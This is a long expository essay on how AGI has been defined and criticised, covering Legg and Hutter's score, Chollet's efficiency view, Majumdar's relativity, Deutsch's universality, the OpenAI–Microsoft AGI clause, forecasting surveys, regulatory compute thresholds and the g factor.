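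Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much a badly chosen reference machine can affect the score. They take any behaviour that a program could produce, such as doing nothing, and design a machine that gives great weight to one peculiar environment. That environment seems normal as long as the agent keeps to the chosen behaviour, but after a single departure it never gives any reward again. On that machine, doing nothing is nearly the most intelligent policy possible. An AIXI built around one machine can also score close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter, the latter of whom co-devised the score, conclude that it is "entirely subjective".

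They call their machines unnatural, but excluding such machines would require a natural one to use instead, and nobody has found one. Markus Müller tried to favour machines that other machines can easily simulate, but the calculation never settles on a stable set of weights. Another idea is to allow only machines that need a short program to translate to and from some accepted machine, but somebody still has to choose the accepted machine.

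The same paper also limits the previous section's idea that one mind is better than another if it is at least as good at every task and better at some. If "every task" includes every environment that a computer could simulate, no agent is better than any other in this sense. For any two agents that behave differently, Leike and Hutter can construct an environment that rewards one and punishes the other from the moment their actions first differ. So people have to decide which tasks count before they can compare minds. Leaving some environments out loses little, since nobody needs a machine to do well in a world designed to punish it. A machine that outdid people at every task they care about would rank higher than people however those tasks were weighted.

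### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that any two methods of searching for a solution do equally well on average across every possible problem. Their "no free lunch" theorem is the best-known theorem against all-purpose problem solvers. It implies that a method that beats guesswork on some problems must do worse than guesswork on others. This looks like the trade-off that Pinker's argument depends on and that Kelly assumes.

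Learning has a similar limit. Suppose someone sees nine digits, each 0 or 1, and has to predict the tenth. Each run of nine begins two of the 1,024 possible ten-digit sequences, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. Across all 1,024 sequences, then, every method is right half the time, whether it looks for patterns, ignores them or bets against them.

The result depends on giving every possible problem equal weight. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the tasks that matter in our universe are not an even sample of all possible problems, because the laws of physics make it a specialised environment. If all sequences of events were equally likely, a fire that had burned someone a hundred times would be as likely to freeze them the next time as to burn them again, and no animal could learn anything. In our world, one method can beat another on every problem that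 anyone meets, because its offsetting losses can all fall on patternless problems that nobody meets.

The theorem rules out a learner that makes no assumptions about the world, and therefore a machine that could solve any problem. It doesn't rule out a machine with human breadth, because it applies equally to people, who already have that breadth. François Chollet, who wrote his paper while at Google, considers the need for assumptions to be the theorem's central message. He thinks people learn so quickly because of the assumptions they are born with. Legg and Hutter also make an assumption, that simple worlds matter more than complicated ones.

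### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by skill, because developers can make a program more skilled without making it more intelligent, by writing their own knowledge into it or training it on enormous amounts of data. He gives the example of a program that stores every situation it has met, along with the right response, and matches each new situation to the nearest stored one. With unlimited data it could master any video game, but it could hardly cope with anything unlike its data. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because people aren't born knowing chess and have to learn it with the same mind that learns everything else. The inference doesn't work for a machine that reached the same standard in another way.

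Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. To compare two systems, a researcher would choose a range of tasks and measure how much skill each system gains from its starting knowledge (its "priors") and its experience. Less familiar tasks count for more. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of skill at an unfamiliar card game, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million. By Chollet's definition, the first program is far more intelligent.

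The researcher has to choose a range of tasks because even human intelligence has limits. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when psychologists ask them for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules of thumb. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, but are much worse at it in three and can't do it in four. Chollet compares the mind with the body, which evolved to run on the savanna and can also climb Everest, but would not survive on Venus.

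Chollet concludes that it is "conceptually unsound" to make AGI a goal in an absolute sense. Pinker would agree, but Chollet thinks engineers may one day build more than gadgets, including systems that cover the same range of tasks as people and learn as efficiently. He sees no reason in principle why machines could not learn more efficiently than people, and he allows that they could also cover a wider range of tasks. He also rejects the view that the mind is only a collection of special-purpose programs. His work is good evidence that someone can accept Pinker's objection to a universal problem solver and still expect a machine to surpass people.

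Legg and Hutter give credit for learning from little experience, because a slow learner misses rewards. But they also give credit for skill that an agent has from the start, and they deliberately leave out computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

The choice between these definitions matters in practice. Suppose a system can do most office jobs because it has read most of what people have ever written. Chollet might give it a low score because it needed far more experience than any office worker, even though it would put office workers out of a job. His definition suits a researcher who wants to know how good a learning method is. Gubrud's depends on whether machines can replace people, so it would be more useful to a ministry of labour.

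*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's paper, questions whether efficient learning covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is one form of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that Chollet's tests, the ARC-AGI benchmarks, may only measure skill at one class of puzzle. That would be a fault in the tests rather than the definition, which others could apply with different tests.

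### General at which tasks?

Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, and Chollet has to choose a range of tasks. Angshul Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this kind of choice part of the definition. Majumdar says nobody can call a system an AGI without specifying a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, a way of scoring the results, and a budget of time and computing power.

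Given those choices, a system is an AGI if it meets nine conditions. It must do well on most of the tasks, adapt quickly to new ones, use practice on some tasks to do better on others, combine tasks and cope with small disturbances. It must also pursue goals that people describe to it, do better with tools than without, judge its own chances of success accurately and respect constraints. Oddly, a system that scored perfectly without tools wouldn't count as an AGI, because tools have to raise the score by a fixed margin.

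Majumdar argues that "this system is an AGI" is undefined if nobody has specified the tasks, and that most forecasts of when AGI will arrive are therefore "category errors". He supports this with theorems, several of which prove less than he claims.

| Majumdar's conclusion | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|
| Whether a system is an AGI depends on the mix of tasks | A system can pass if the only task is one it does well, and fail if the only task is one it does badly |
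| An arbitrarily small change in the mix can stop a system being an AGI | A change can do this if it is larger than the failure rate that the definition allows |
| Nothing can be an AGI whatever the mix | A system's lowest average, over all possible mixes, is its score on its worst task |
| Nothing can withstand every kind of disturbance | A system that a disturbance sometimes harms fails a standard that allows no failures |
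| No program can certify that a system is an AGI | No program can judge the behaviour of all other programs, if some of them may run for ever |

Suppose the definition allows a system to fail at 5% of the tasks. Replacing 6% of the tasks with ones the system can't do would disqualify it, but 6% is not an arbitrarily small change. A smaller change would be enough only if the system was already failing at some of the tasks, and an arbitrarily small change would be enough only if it was already at the 5% limit.

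The theorem about mixes of tasks even counts against Majumdar's conclusion. If a system scores at least 0.9 on every task in a list, its average is at least 0.9 however often each task comes up, so it would pass a fixed mark of 0.9 under every mix of those tasks.

Majumdar relies on Rice's theorem for the last row, which rules out any general method for deciding what programs will do. The theorem depends on the possibility that a program never stops, but Majumdar's systems have to finish within a budget. If the list of tasks is finite, an examiner could run a system on all of them and look at the scores. Even where Rice's theorem applies, it only rules out a method that works for every program, so a proof about a particular program may still be possible.

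Majumdar's basic point holds despite these problems, because how general a system is does depend on the tasks. But a relative idea can still be definite. Speed is relative too, yet a speed limit is definite because everyone understands that it is measured relative to the road. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 could name the paid jobs that Americans did in 2025, weight them by hours worked and state how well the machine must do them. The prediction would then be definite enough to be wrong. Majumdar is right to complain about forecasters who don't do this, but the fault is in their forecasts and is easy to correct.

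### The argument from universal computers

Deutsch, who helped found the theory of quantum computing, believes there is an absolute kind of generality. The full argument he put to Pinker on Walker's podcast runs roughly as follows.

1. A universal Turing machine can perform any computation that any physical object can perform.
2. An ordinary computer is a good approximation to a universal Turing machine, except that its memory is finite and it will eventually break down.
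3. A brain is a physical object, so some computer program could do whatever a brain does. An AGI is therefore possible.
4. Nothing can compute more than a universal Turing machine can, so an AGI is also the most that any machine could be.

Deutsch also holds that people are already universal, because they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. If he is right, any other mind, including a machine, could exceed a human mind only in speed or memory, not in what it could understand. People can also add to their own speed and memory with computers.

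The case that AGI is possible is strong. It assumes that a computer could simulate everything a brain does, and Legg and Hutter note there is no evidence against simulating even the whole physical universe. Deutsch agrees with Pinker that the argument gives engineers very little guidance. He says a universal computer has hardly any built-in knowledge, so the real problem is creating the knowledge needed to write the program.

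The claim that people are at the ceiling is much weaker. A universal computer can run any program, but that doesn't mean the program it is running can understand everything. The chip in Deutsch's washing machine is also universal, and it understands nothing. A clerk with enough paper could carry out the instructions of a chess program by hand without seeing why its moves were good. Chollet denies that people are universal. He accepts that they can do more when they work together over long periods or use tools, but says the gain is incremental and falls short of universality. Deutsch could reply that science has already taken people far beyond anything evolution prepared them for. That is a real argument, but it rests on the history of science, and the theory of computation can't settle the matter.

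A difference in speed alone, like that between Einstein and Aaronson's sped-up version of him, could also be enormous. If a chess program examines a hundred million positions in a second, a person who examined one position a second would need more than three years to match it. So Deutsch's ceiling would exclude the strongly superhuman minds that Vinge imagined, but not a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

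### How coherent each definition is

The definitions do not all make general intelligence coherent in the same way.

| Definition | Recognisable | Realisable | Unified | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's score | Only roughly, because nobody can calculate it | Yes for high scores, but no computer can be AIXI | No, it is a weighted total | Yes, once someone chooses a reference machine |
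| Chollet's efficiency | Yes, if testers know what a system started with and what it has experienced | Yes, since people have it | Partly, because it describes one ability but averages it over many tasks | Yes, while the range of tasks stays the same |
| Majumdar's nine conditions | Yes, once someone specifies the tasks and pass marks | It depends on the tasks | No, it is a bundle of requirements | Yes, while the tasks and pass marks stay the same |
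| Deutsch's universality | No, because he offers no test for it | Yes, if a computer can simulate a brain | Yes, if minds really are either universal or not | Yes |

A weakness of Legg and Hutter's score is that it depends on the choice of reference machine, just as a decathlete's score depends on the points table. The score is still exact, and its definition doesn't change as machines improve.

Deutsch describes a single property that a mind either has or lacks, and he has the best argument that a machine could have it. But his argument provides no way to test whether a particular program is an AGI. Majumdar's conditions would be far more useful for that, although they don't describe a single property, and another author might have chosen a different number of them.

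## The case that AGI is a vague word, useful at a distance or not at all

Most people who talk about AGI have none of these definitions in mind, and many have never settled on one of their own. Some critics think the main problem with the word is that people use it for too many different things. Unlike Pinker, most of them don't claim that a general machine is impossible. They disagree with one another about whether the word is still worth keeping.

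### The cloud and the Bay Area

Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept, a spread of related ideas that people treat as one. A definition may require a machine to match people or to exceed them. It may cover every kind of task or only mental ones, and require success at most of those tasks or all of them. It may measure the valuable work a machine can do or how efficiently the machine learns. Those four choices allow sixteen definitions, and the choice of which people to compare the machine with allows more.

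For a long time the choice of definition hardly mattered, because the narrow AI of the day fell far short of all sixteen. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares this to driving to the Bay Area. A driver from the far side of the country can head there for days without choosing a city. Near the end, "the Bay Area" is too vague a destination, because San Francisco, Oakland and San Jose are on different roads.

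Toner thinks AI has now reached that stage. Machines' abilities are uneven, so a system can meet one definition while still far from meeting another. If machines had improved smoothly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, they might have met all the definitions at about the same time. Toner notes that serious people have been announcing that AGI has arrived since April 2025, while others still expect it to take a decade or more.

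*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* applies five kinds of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many mental tasks. The claim holds only under the definition based on performance. It fails under three others, including the kind that measures how efficiently a system learns. Under the fifth, which is economic, the claim can't be judged without evidence that machines are replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results deserve less trust than the general finding that the answer depends on the definition.

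"AGI" is both vague and ambiguous. It is vague in the way "tall" is, because nobody can say exactly where it starts to apply. But everyone measures height in the same way and agrees that most professional basketball players are tall, whereas people who talk about AGI measure different things. Toner imagines three people who use the word in one conversation. The first means o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, with access to tools. The second means an AI that could run civilisation without people. The third means a machine that works exactly like a human brain, including consciousness, and so might refuse to call the second person's machine an AGI whatever it could do. A precise threshold would remove the vagueness, but the three would still have to agree on what to measure.

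Irving's comparison answers one worry raised by Pinker's argument, that a laboratory trying to build AGI has no describable goal. A driver can make progress towards the Bay Area without having an address there. But the towns of the Bay Area are close together, and someone who reaches Oakland by mistake can be in San Jose in about an hour. Nobody knows whether a system that met one definition of AGI would be similarly close to meeting the others. A system that could do most office jobs might still be decades away from meeting Chollet's definition.

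Toner would replace the word according to what the speaker wants to say. Someone who expects AI to change the world suddenly at some point should name the milestone that will cause the change. She suggests four:

- AI that does all AI research, which could lead to an intelligence explosion
- AI as adaptable as people, which could cause huge and permanent job losses
- AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, and could therefore dispense with them
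- AI that is conscious, or for some other reason deserves moral consideration

Someone who only means that AI still has a long way to go can say so, or can say "superintelligence". Toner considers that word just as fuzzy, but she thinks the fuzziness does no harm because today's systems are still far from superintelligence. She says the word will stop being useful as machines get closer to it.

Toner also passes on a complaint from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra that phrases such as "cognitive tasks" and "virtually all" make people's eyes glaze over and mean different things to different readers. She therefore recommends vivid events that would be hard to miss, such as a civilisation's energy output growing tenfold every year, or probes travelling to other stars at nearly the speed of light. However, these are things a machine might bring about, and they don't describe the machine itself.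 Someone could agree that a computer was superintelligent and still deny that it would build star probes.

### Two kinds of objection

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to stop treating AGI as the goal of their field. They list six "traps", which mix complaints about the concept with complaints about its politics. One way to separate the two is to ask whether a complaint would still hold if everybody agreed on a definition.

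Their first complaint, that a shared word gives a false impression of shared goals, would not hold, and neither would most of their second, that vague goals produce bad science. If a team calls its result a step towards AGI, no experiment could refute the claim. A vague goal also blurs the difference between testing a hypothesis and exploring, because researchers can see what their system happened to do and then describe that as their aim.

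A third complaint is about the word "general". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues count eight meanings of generality in the technical literature, including the variety of tasks a system performs, whether engineers could train it for any task, how well it performs on new data, and whether its performance surprises people. They think developers rely on generality to put off deciding what a tool is for. They also cite the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who argue that engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a machine meant to work in any environment has none.

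That is a serious problem for anyone who has to certify a chatbot, but a new name wouldn't solve it. An ordinary computer is also general-purpose, but its makers test it against a specification of what each instruction should do, and nobody has a comparable specification for a language model.

Most of the political complaints would remain even if everyone agreed on a definition of AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition expresses a view about which abilities are worth having, and that researchers hide this when they present the choice as purely technical. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which doesn't count unpaid work such as looking after one's own children. The paper's other political complaints are that money and fashion have made AGI the goal without good reason,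 that the people whose lives it would change have little say, and that the race to build it favours the few companies with enough computers.

Other critics focus more on the politics. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object even to the term "AI", which they regard as marketing for a jumble of different technologies. They would rather ask what a particular system automates and who benefits. In *AGI: the illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025), the internet-governance scholar Milton Mueller makes the political objection stated in his title and a conceptual objection close to Pinker's. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues quote an earlier paper in which Mueller calls AGI "a meaningless concept, an emperor with no clothes".

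Calling AGI "meaningless" goes too far, since some definitions, such as Gubrud's, are clear enough to test. Critics who call the word meaningless and also warn that people are wrong to expect AGI contradict themselves, because a prediction with no content can't be wrong.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) offers a theory of how the vagueness and the politics are connected. Ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints its buyers. In "deep hype", promoters promise to transform civilisation at some unspecified time, so nobody can check the promise and investors can go on believing it. Vague technologies survive disappointment more easily because their promoters can always reinterpret what they promised. Insulin, by contrast, had a definite job, so everyone would have noticed if it had failed. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the promise of AGI also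 helps technology investors present regulation as obsolete and themselves as the proper guardians of humanity's future.

This theory explains how people could keep investing in AGI even if it were impossible. It gives no reason to think AGI is impossible, since extravagant promises also drew investors to railways and the internet. But it does identify a problem that Toner's account leaves out, which is that some people gain from the word's vagueness and so have a reason not to clear it up.

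### Love, justice and privacy

The usual reply is that many useful words are vague. Toner concedes this, and gives love, life, justice and freedom as examples. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede it too, citing work on privacy which holds that disagreement about the word is desirable because it lets the idea adapt as technology and society change. They also accept that fairness has several mathematical definitions that cannot all hold at once, but they don't ask anyone to stop pursuing it.

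*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* treats "intelligence" as a partial example of what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an "essentially contested" idea, because the word both describes a mind and praises it. People who value different abilities will therefore keep disagreeing about whether a machine is intelligent, even when they agree about everything it can do.

The reply shows that a vague word can be useful, but it is weaker as a defence of "AGI" in particular. People know that they disagree about justice and argue about it openly, whereas two people can talk about AGI for an hour without noticing that they mean different things. Societies also rarely decide cases using the word "justice" alone. Legislatures define theft in order to punish it, and banks don't set the repayment date of a loan as the day justice is achieved.

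A different reply is that researchers should define AGI better. A proposal from Google DeepMind, by Meredith Ringel Morris and others, grades systems by how well they perform and across how wide a range of tasks, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss this proposal and admit that such work avoids some of the traps, and that they can't rule out a version of AGI that avoids the rest. They still prefer to give up AGI as a goal, partly because they want the field to have many specific goals, and partly because they think "intelligence" and "generality" will attract hype however carefully anyone defines them. If the field must have a single goal, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as vague as AGI, since people have long disagreed about what benefits human beings.

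### When a contract depended on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft made a contract depend on the word "AGI". In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, which was investing in the company. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work" without explaining how to count such work or how much of it is "most".

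In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might decide too early. Both reports can be true if OpenAI was to decide whether it had met the profit test.

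A sum of money is easier to check than general intelligence, but it is a poor measure of what a machine can do. A program that only designed drugs might earn $100 billion, while a machine that could do any job might never earn that much if ten competitors sold equally good machines and drove the price down. The test made sense for investors, who wanted their return before they gave up their rights.

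The companies changed the arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service, until AGI. It would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

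Lawyers often deal with vague words in this way. Nobody can define "reasonable care" exactly, so courts ask a judge or jury whether a particular driver took it. This works partly because judges can consult many earlier cases, and an AGI panel would have had none. The experts would at least have had a text to interpret, since the companies said in February 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI was unchanged.

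The October agreement had already made Microsoft less dependent on the word "AGI". Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last through 2032 and include models built after AGI. The companies also set a measurable limit on the computing Microsoft could use if it tried to build an AGI from OpenAI's technology before any declaration of AGI.

The clause disappeared six months later, in April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft would keep its licence through 2032, but other companies could now have one too. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported that the companies had removed it. The Brazilian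 magazine Exame, in *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), added that there was no longer a panel and that OpenAI no longer had to announce that it had reached AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft tried a public definition, a profit test and a panel, and ended up with fixed dates. They also had commercial reasons to renegotiate, so the change doesn't by itself show that the word was too vague for a contract. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared would break their agreement. Exame also mentions OpenAI's preparations to go public. The best evidence that vagueness mattered is Microsoft's reported fear of a premature declaration of AGI, because a clear definition would have given it much less to fear.

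OpenAI's leaders now speak of AGI more loosely. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025, according to Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to judge, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He also said that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, citing The New Stack. Under the old contract, a similar remark might have cost Microsoft billions of dollars. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is still in place.

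### Forecasts of different things

Majumdar complains that most forecasters of AGI don't specify the tasks, but the forecasting website Metaculus does. Its two questions about the arrival of general AI both replace the idea with a list of tests that a single system must pass.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A fairly easy version of the Turing test | A two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, including images and sound |
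| Knowledge and reasoning | Sentences with ambiguous pronouns, and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam | Questions from dozens of academic subjects |
| Other skills | Learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play | Solving programming problems, and assembling a complicated model car from its instructions |

Forecasters on the site have usually expected the second list to take several years longer. Some of that gap comes from robotics. The model car requires a robot with good hands, so a system that outdid every living scientist but couldn't control a robot would not meet the second list. Many people would still call that system an AGI, and some would call it a superintelligence. The two dates are forecasts of different events, so it is a mistake to quote them as an optimistic and a pessimistic forecast of the same one.

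A survey by the research group AI Impacts is more troubling, because its two questions should have had almost the same answer. In 2023 the group surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers and randomly assigned them different versions of a question about human-level machines. Some estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* reports that the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

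The answers are 69 years apart, and they are in the wrong order. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. AI Impacts told both groups to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human. The gap therefore shouldn't reflect parts of a job that go beyond its tasks, such as patients wanting a human nurse.

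Respondents were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so the gap almost certainly comes from the questions rather than from differences between the people. The exact wording may not be the only cause. Those asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have made them think of obstacles that people asked about "every task" did not.

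In 2023 the earlier of the two dates was 24 years away, and changing the question moved the forecast by nearly three times that long. Wording alone could therefore explain a difference of twenty or thirty years between two surveys of AGI, though it may not always do so. The researchers were very uncertain even under a single definition. For the question about tasks, their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

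Toner's advice to be specific would therefore help forecasts less than one might hope. AI Impacts avoided the word AGI and asked two fairly precise questions, but the answers still contradicted each other. A clear definition lets people check later who was right, but it doesn't prevent them from forming inconsistent expectations.

### What laws and laboratories use instead

Legislators have mostly avoided the word AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has rules for "general-purpose AI models", meaning models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Toner jokes that this term is "obviously a totally different thing" from artificial general intelligence. The Act's definition is about as vague as most definitions of AGI, so the legislators added a numerical threshold. The Act imposes extra duties on the makers of models that pose "systemic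 risk", and it presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. A Californian law of 2025 on the most advanced models uses a threshold of 10^26.

Engineers can estimate this number before they start training. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need

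6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 operations,

which is just under the European threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10^25, which is just over.

The two models would be almost equally capable. A compute threshold is easy to recognise and stays fixed, but it measures the computation used in training rather than the model's abilities. As training methods improve, a developer can get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a threshold that covers only the most powerful models one year may miss equally powerful ones a few years later. The European legislators allowed for this by leaving officials to judge the harder cases. The Commission can add a model below the threshold, and a company can argue that a model above it doesn't pose a systemic risk.

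AI companies tend to define particular dangerous abilities. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI research. A model reaches the "High" level for weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches "High" for AI research if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Each level requires the company to take precautions.

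Words such as "meaningful" are still vague, but people can at least design an experiment, such as giving one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then comparing their plans. A threshold that can be tested this way is the kind of specific goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask for. Setting a threshold for each danger also resembles Pinker's advice to treat dangers separately. The difference, which matters to his argument, is that the same model can cross several thresholds, because training it to be better at programming and science in general may also make it better at hacking and biology.

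Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disliked the term "AGI", which he found imprecise and too closely tied to science fiction. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he instead described "powerful AI". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could do anything a person can do through a computer, and could work on its own for days or weeks at a task. It would work perhaps ten to a hundred times as fast as a person, and its owners could run millions of copies. Amodei summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

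An engineer could check the speed, the number of copies and the length of the tasks. "Smarter" and "most relevant fields" are vague in the way Amodei was trying to avoid, though he gives examples, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels. If a machine proved the theorems but wrote bad novels, people would have to argue about whether it was powerful AI, as they now argue about AGI, but they would at least know which of its abilities were in dispute.

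## Whether intelligence is one quantity

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even seemingly unrelated ones. He proposed that a single quantity, g, contributed to performance on all of them. If he was right, and if machines have something similar to g, engineers might improve every ability together by raising it. They would have to improve the abilities one by one if Pinker is right that intelligence is a collection of gadgets.

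Hardly anyone disputes Spearman's observation. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different mental tests at 0.45 to 0.50. A correlation of 0 would mean that one score doesn't help predict another, and 1 would mean that it predicts the other perfectly. The paper also cites studies that found a general factor in orangutans, dogs and deer. Researchers disagree about what causes the pattern.

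### How three tests produce one factor

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.6. A statistician first rescales the scores so that each test has a variance of 1, where variance measures how widely the scores spread. The three variances then add up to 3.

Next, the statistician looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights could produce any variance at all. This sum is called the first principal component. Here the three tests are on an equal footing, so the weights are equal, and the variance of the sum is

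(1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.6) / 3 = 6.6 / 3 = 2.2.

The 1s are the variances of the tests, and 0.6 appears six times because each of the three pairs counts twice. The first component therefore accounts for 2.2 of the 3 units of variance, or 73%. The other two components account for 0.4 each.

Even if three tests were uncorrelated, the first component would still account for 33% of the variance. The share also depends on the number of tests, and a short list tends to give a higher percentage than a long one. When every pair of tests correlates at 0.6, the first component accounts for 73% of the variance with three tests and 63% with twelve.

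The g factor is either a component of this kind or the result of factor analysis, a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. According to Ilić and Gignac, it accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in people's scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) lists reasons to take it seriously. It predicts how well people do at school and at work, and g factors from separate sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. But Krakauer distinguishes this statistical regularity from a single mental capacity that would cause it, which is only a theoretical possibility.

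### Thomson's model

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that the regularity could arise without any such capacity. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 tiny abilities, and people who are good at one are no more likely than anyone else to be good at another. Each test uses a random 600 of them, and a person's score is the sum of those abilities. Any two tests will share about 360 abilities, because the second test uses about 60% of the 600 in the first. The correlation between the tests is the number of shared abilities divided by the number each test uses, which is about 360/600, or 0.6.

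Three such tests therefore produce the same first component as before, which explains 73% of the variance, although this mind has no general ability. Someone with a high g happens to be good at many small things. Other psychologists think that separate abilities help one another grow, which would also produce a general factor. For example, a child who reads well learns more arithmetic from books.

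So a large first component doesn't prove that intelligence is one quantity. But this doesn't help Pinker's argument, because in Thomson's model, improving one of the tiny abilities would raise scores on more than half of all possible tests. Broad improvement requires only that different tasks use many of the same abilities.

### Constantin's challenge

In 2022, Constantin asked Pinker why someone who defends g in people would not extrapolate it. As Aaronson summarises her argument, g accounts for much of the variation in people's test scores and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. It might therefore measure something that would still make sense well above the highest human level, though not at infinity.

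Pinker replied that g only measures differences among people, within the narrow range they occupy. He compared it to the overall rating the magazine Consumer Reports gives a car. A car with a more powerful engine will probably have better suspension and a better sound system too, but that correlation doesn't explain how an engine works, and imagining a "supervehicle" at the top of the scale doesn't help anyone build one. If superintelligence meant a very high IQ, he added, it would have arrived in the 1970s, when a few lines of code could already recall strings of digits far better than any person.

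A person who can repeat a long string of digits is likely to be good at other things, but a program that can do so may be unable to do anything else. So a test that is informative about one species can be useless outside it. IQ also stops making sense not far above the human range, because psychologists define it by how people compare with one another. An IQ of 200 would be six and two-thirds standard deviations above average, or about one person in 75 billion. Only about eight billion people are alive, so nobody could check what such a score meant, let alone an IQ of 1,000.

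Pinker's answer has a weakness, however. He suggests that g probably measures "neural fitness", including the speed of neural transmission and the amount of neural tissue. Engineers can increase a computer's speed and size far more than evolution can increase a brain's. If speed and size make some people better than others at many things at once, they might do the same for machines.

Even the qualities combined in the car rating have a common cause, which is money. A manufacturer that spends more on the engine usually spends more on the sound system too. A larger budget might improve AI in the same way, by paying for separate improvements, or it might fund something that improves every ability together. Researchers can at least find out whether machines' scores on different tests rise and fall together, although Pinker thought it made no sense to ask for the IQ of GPT-3.

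### Language models as test-takers

Developers have released thousands of language models, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Several groups have applied psychologists' methods to the results, with models in place of people.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, concluded that the models' ability consisted of three factors rather than one, and interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting text. Larger models tended to do better on all three. But models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning and worse at predicting text, so a change that helps one ability may harm another. The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor, though a second method, better suited to small samples, produced the same three factors.

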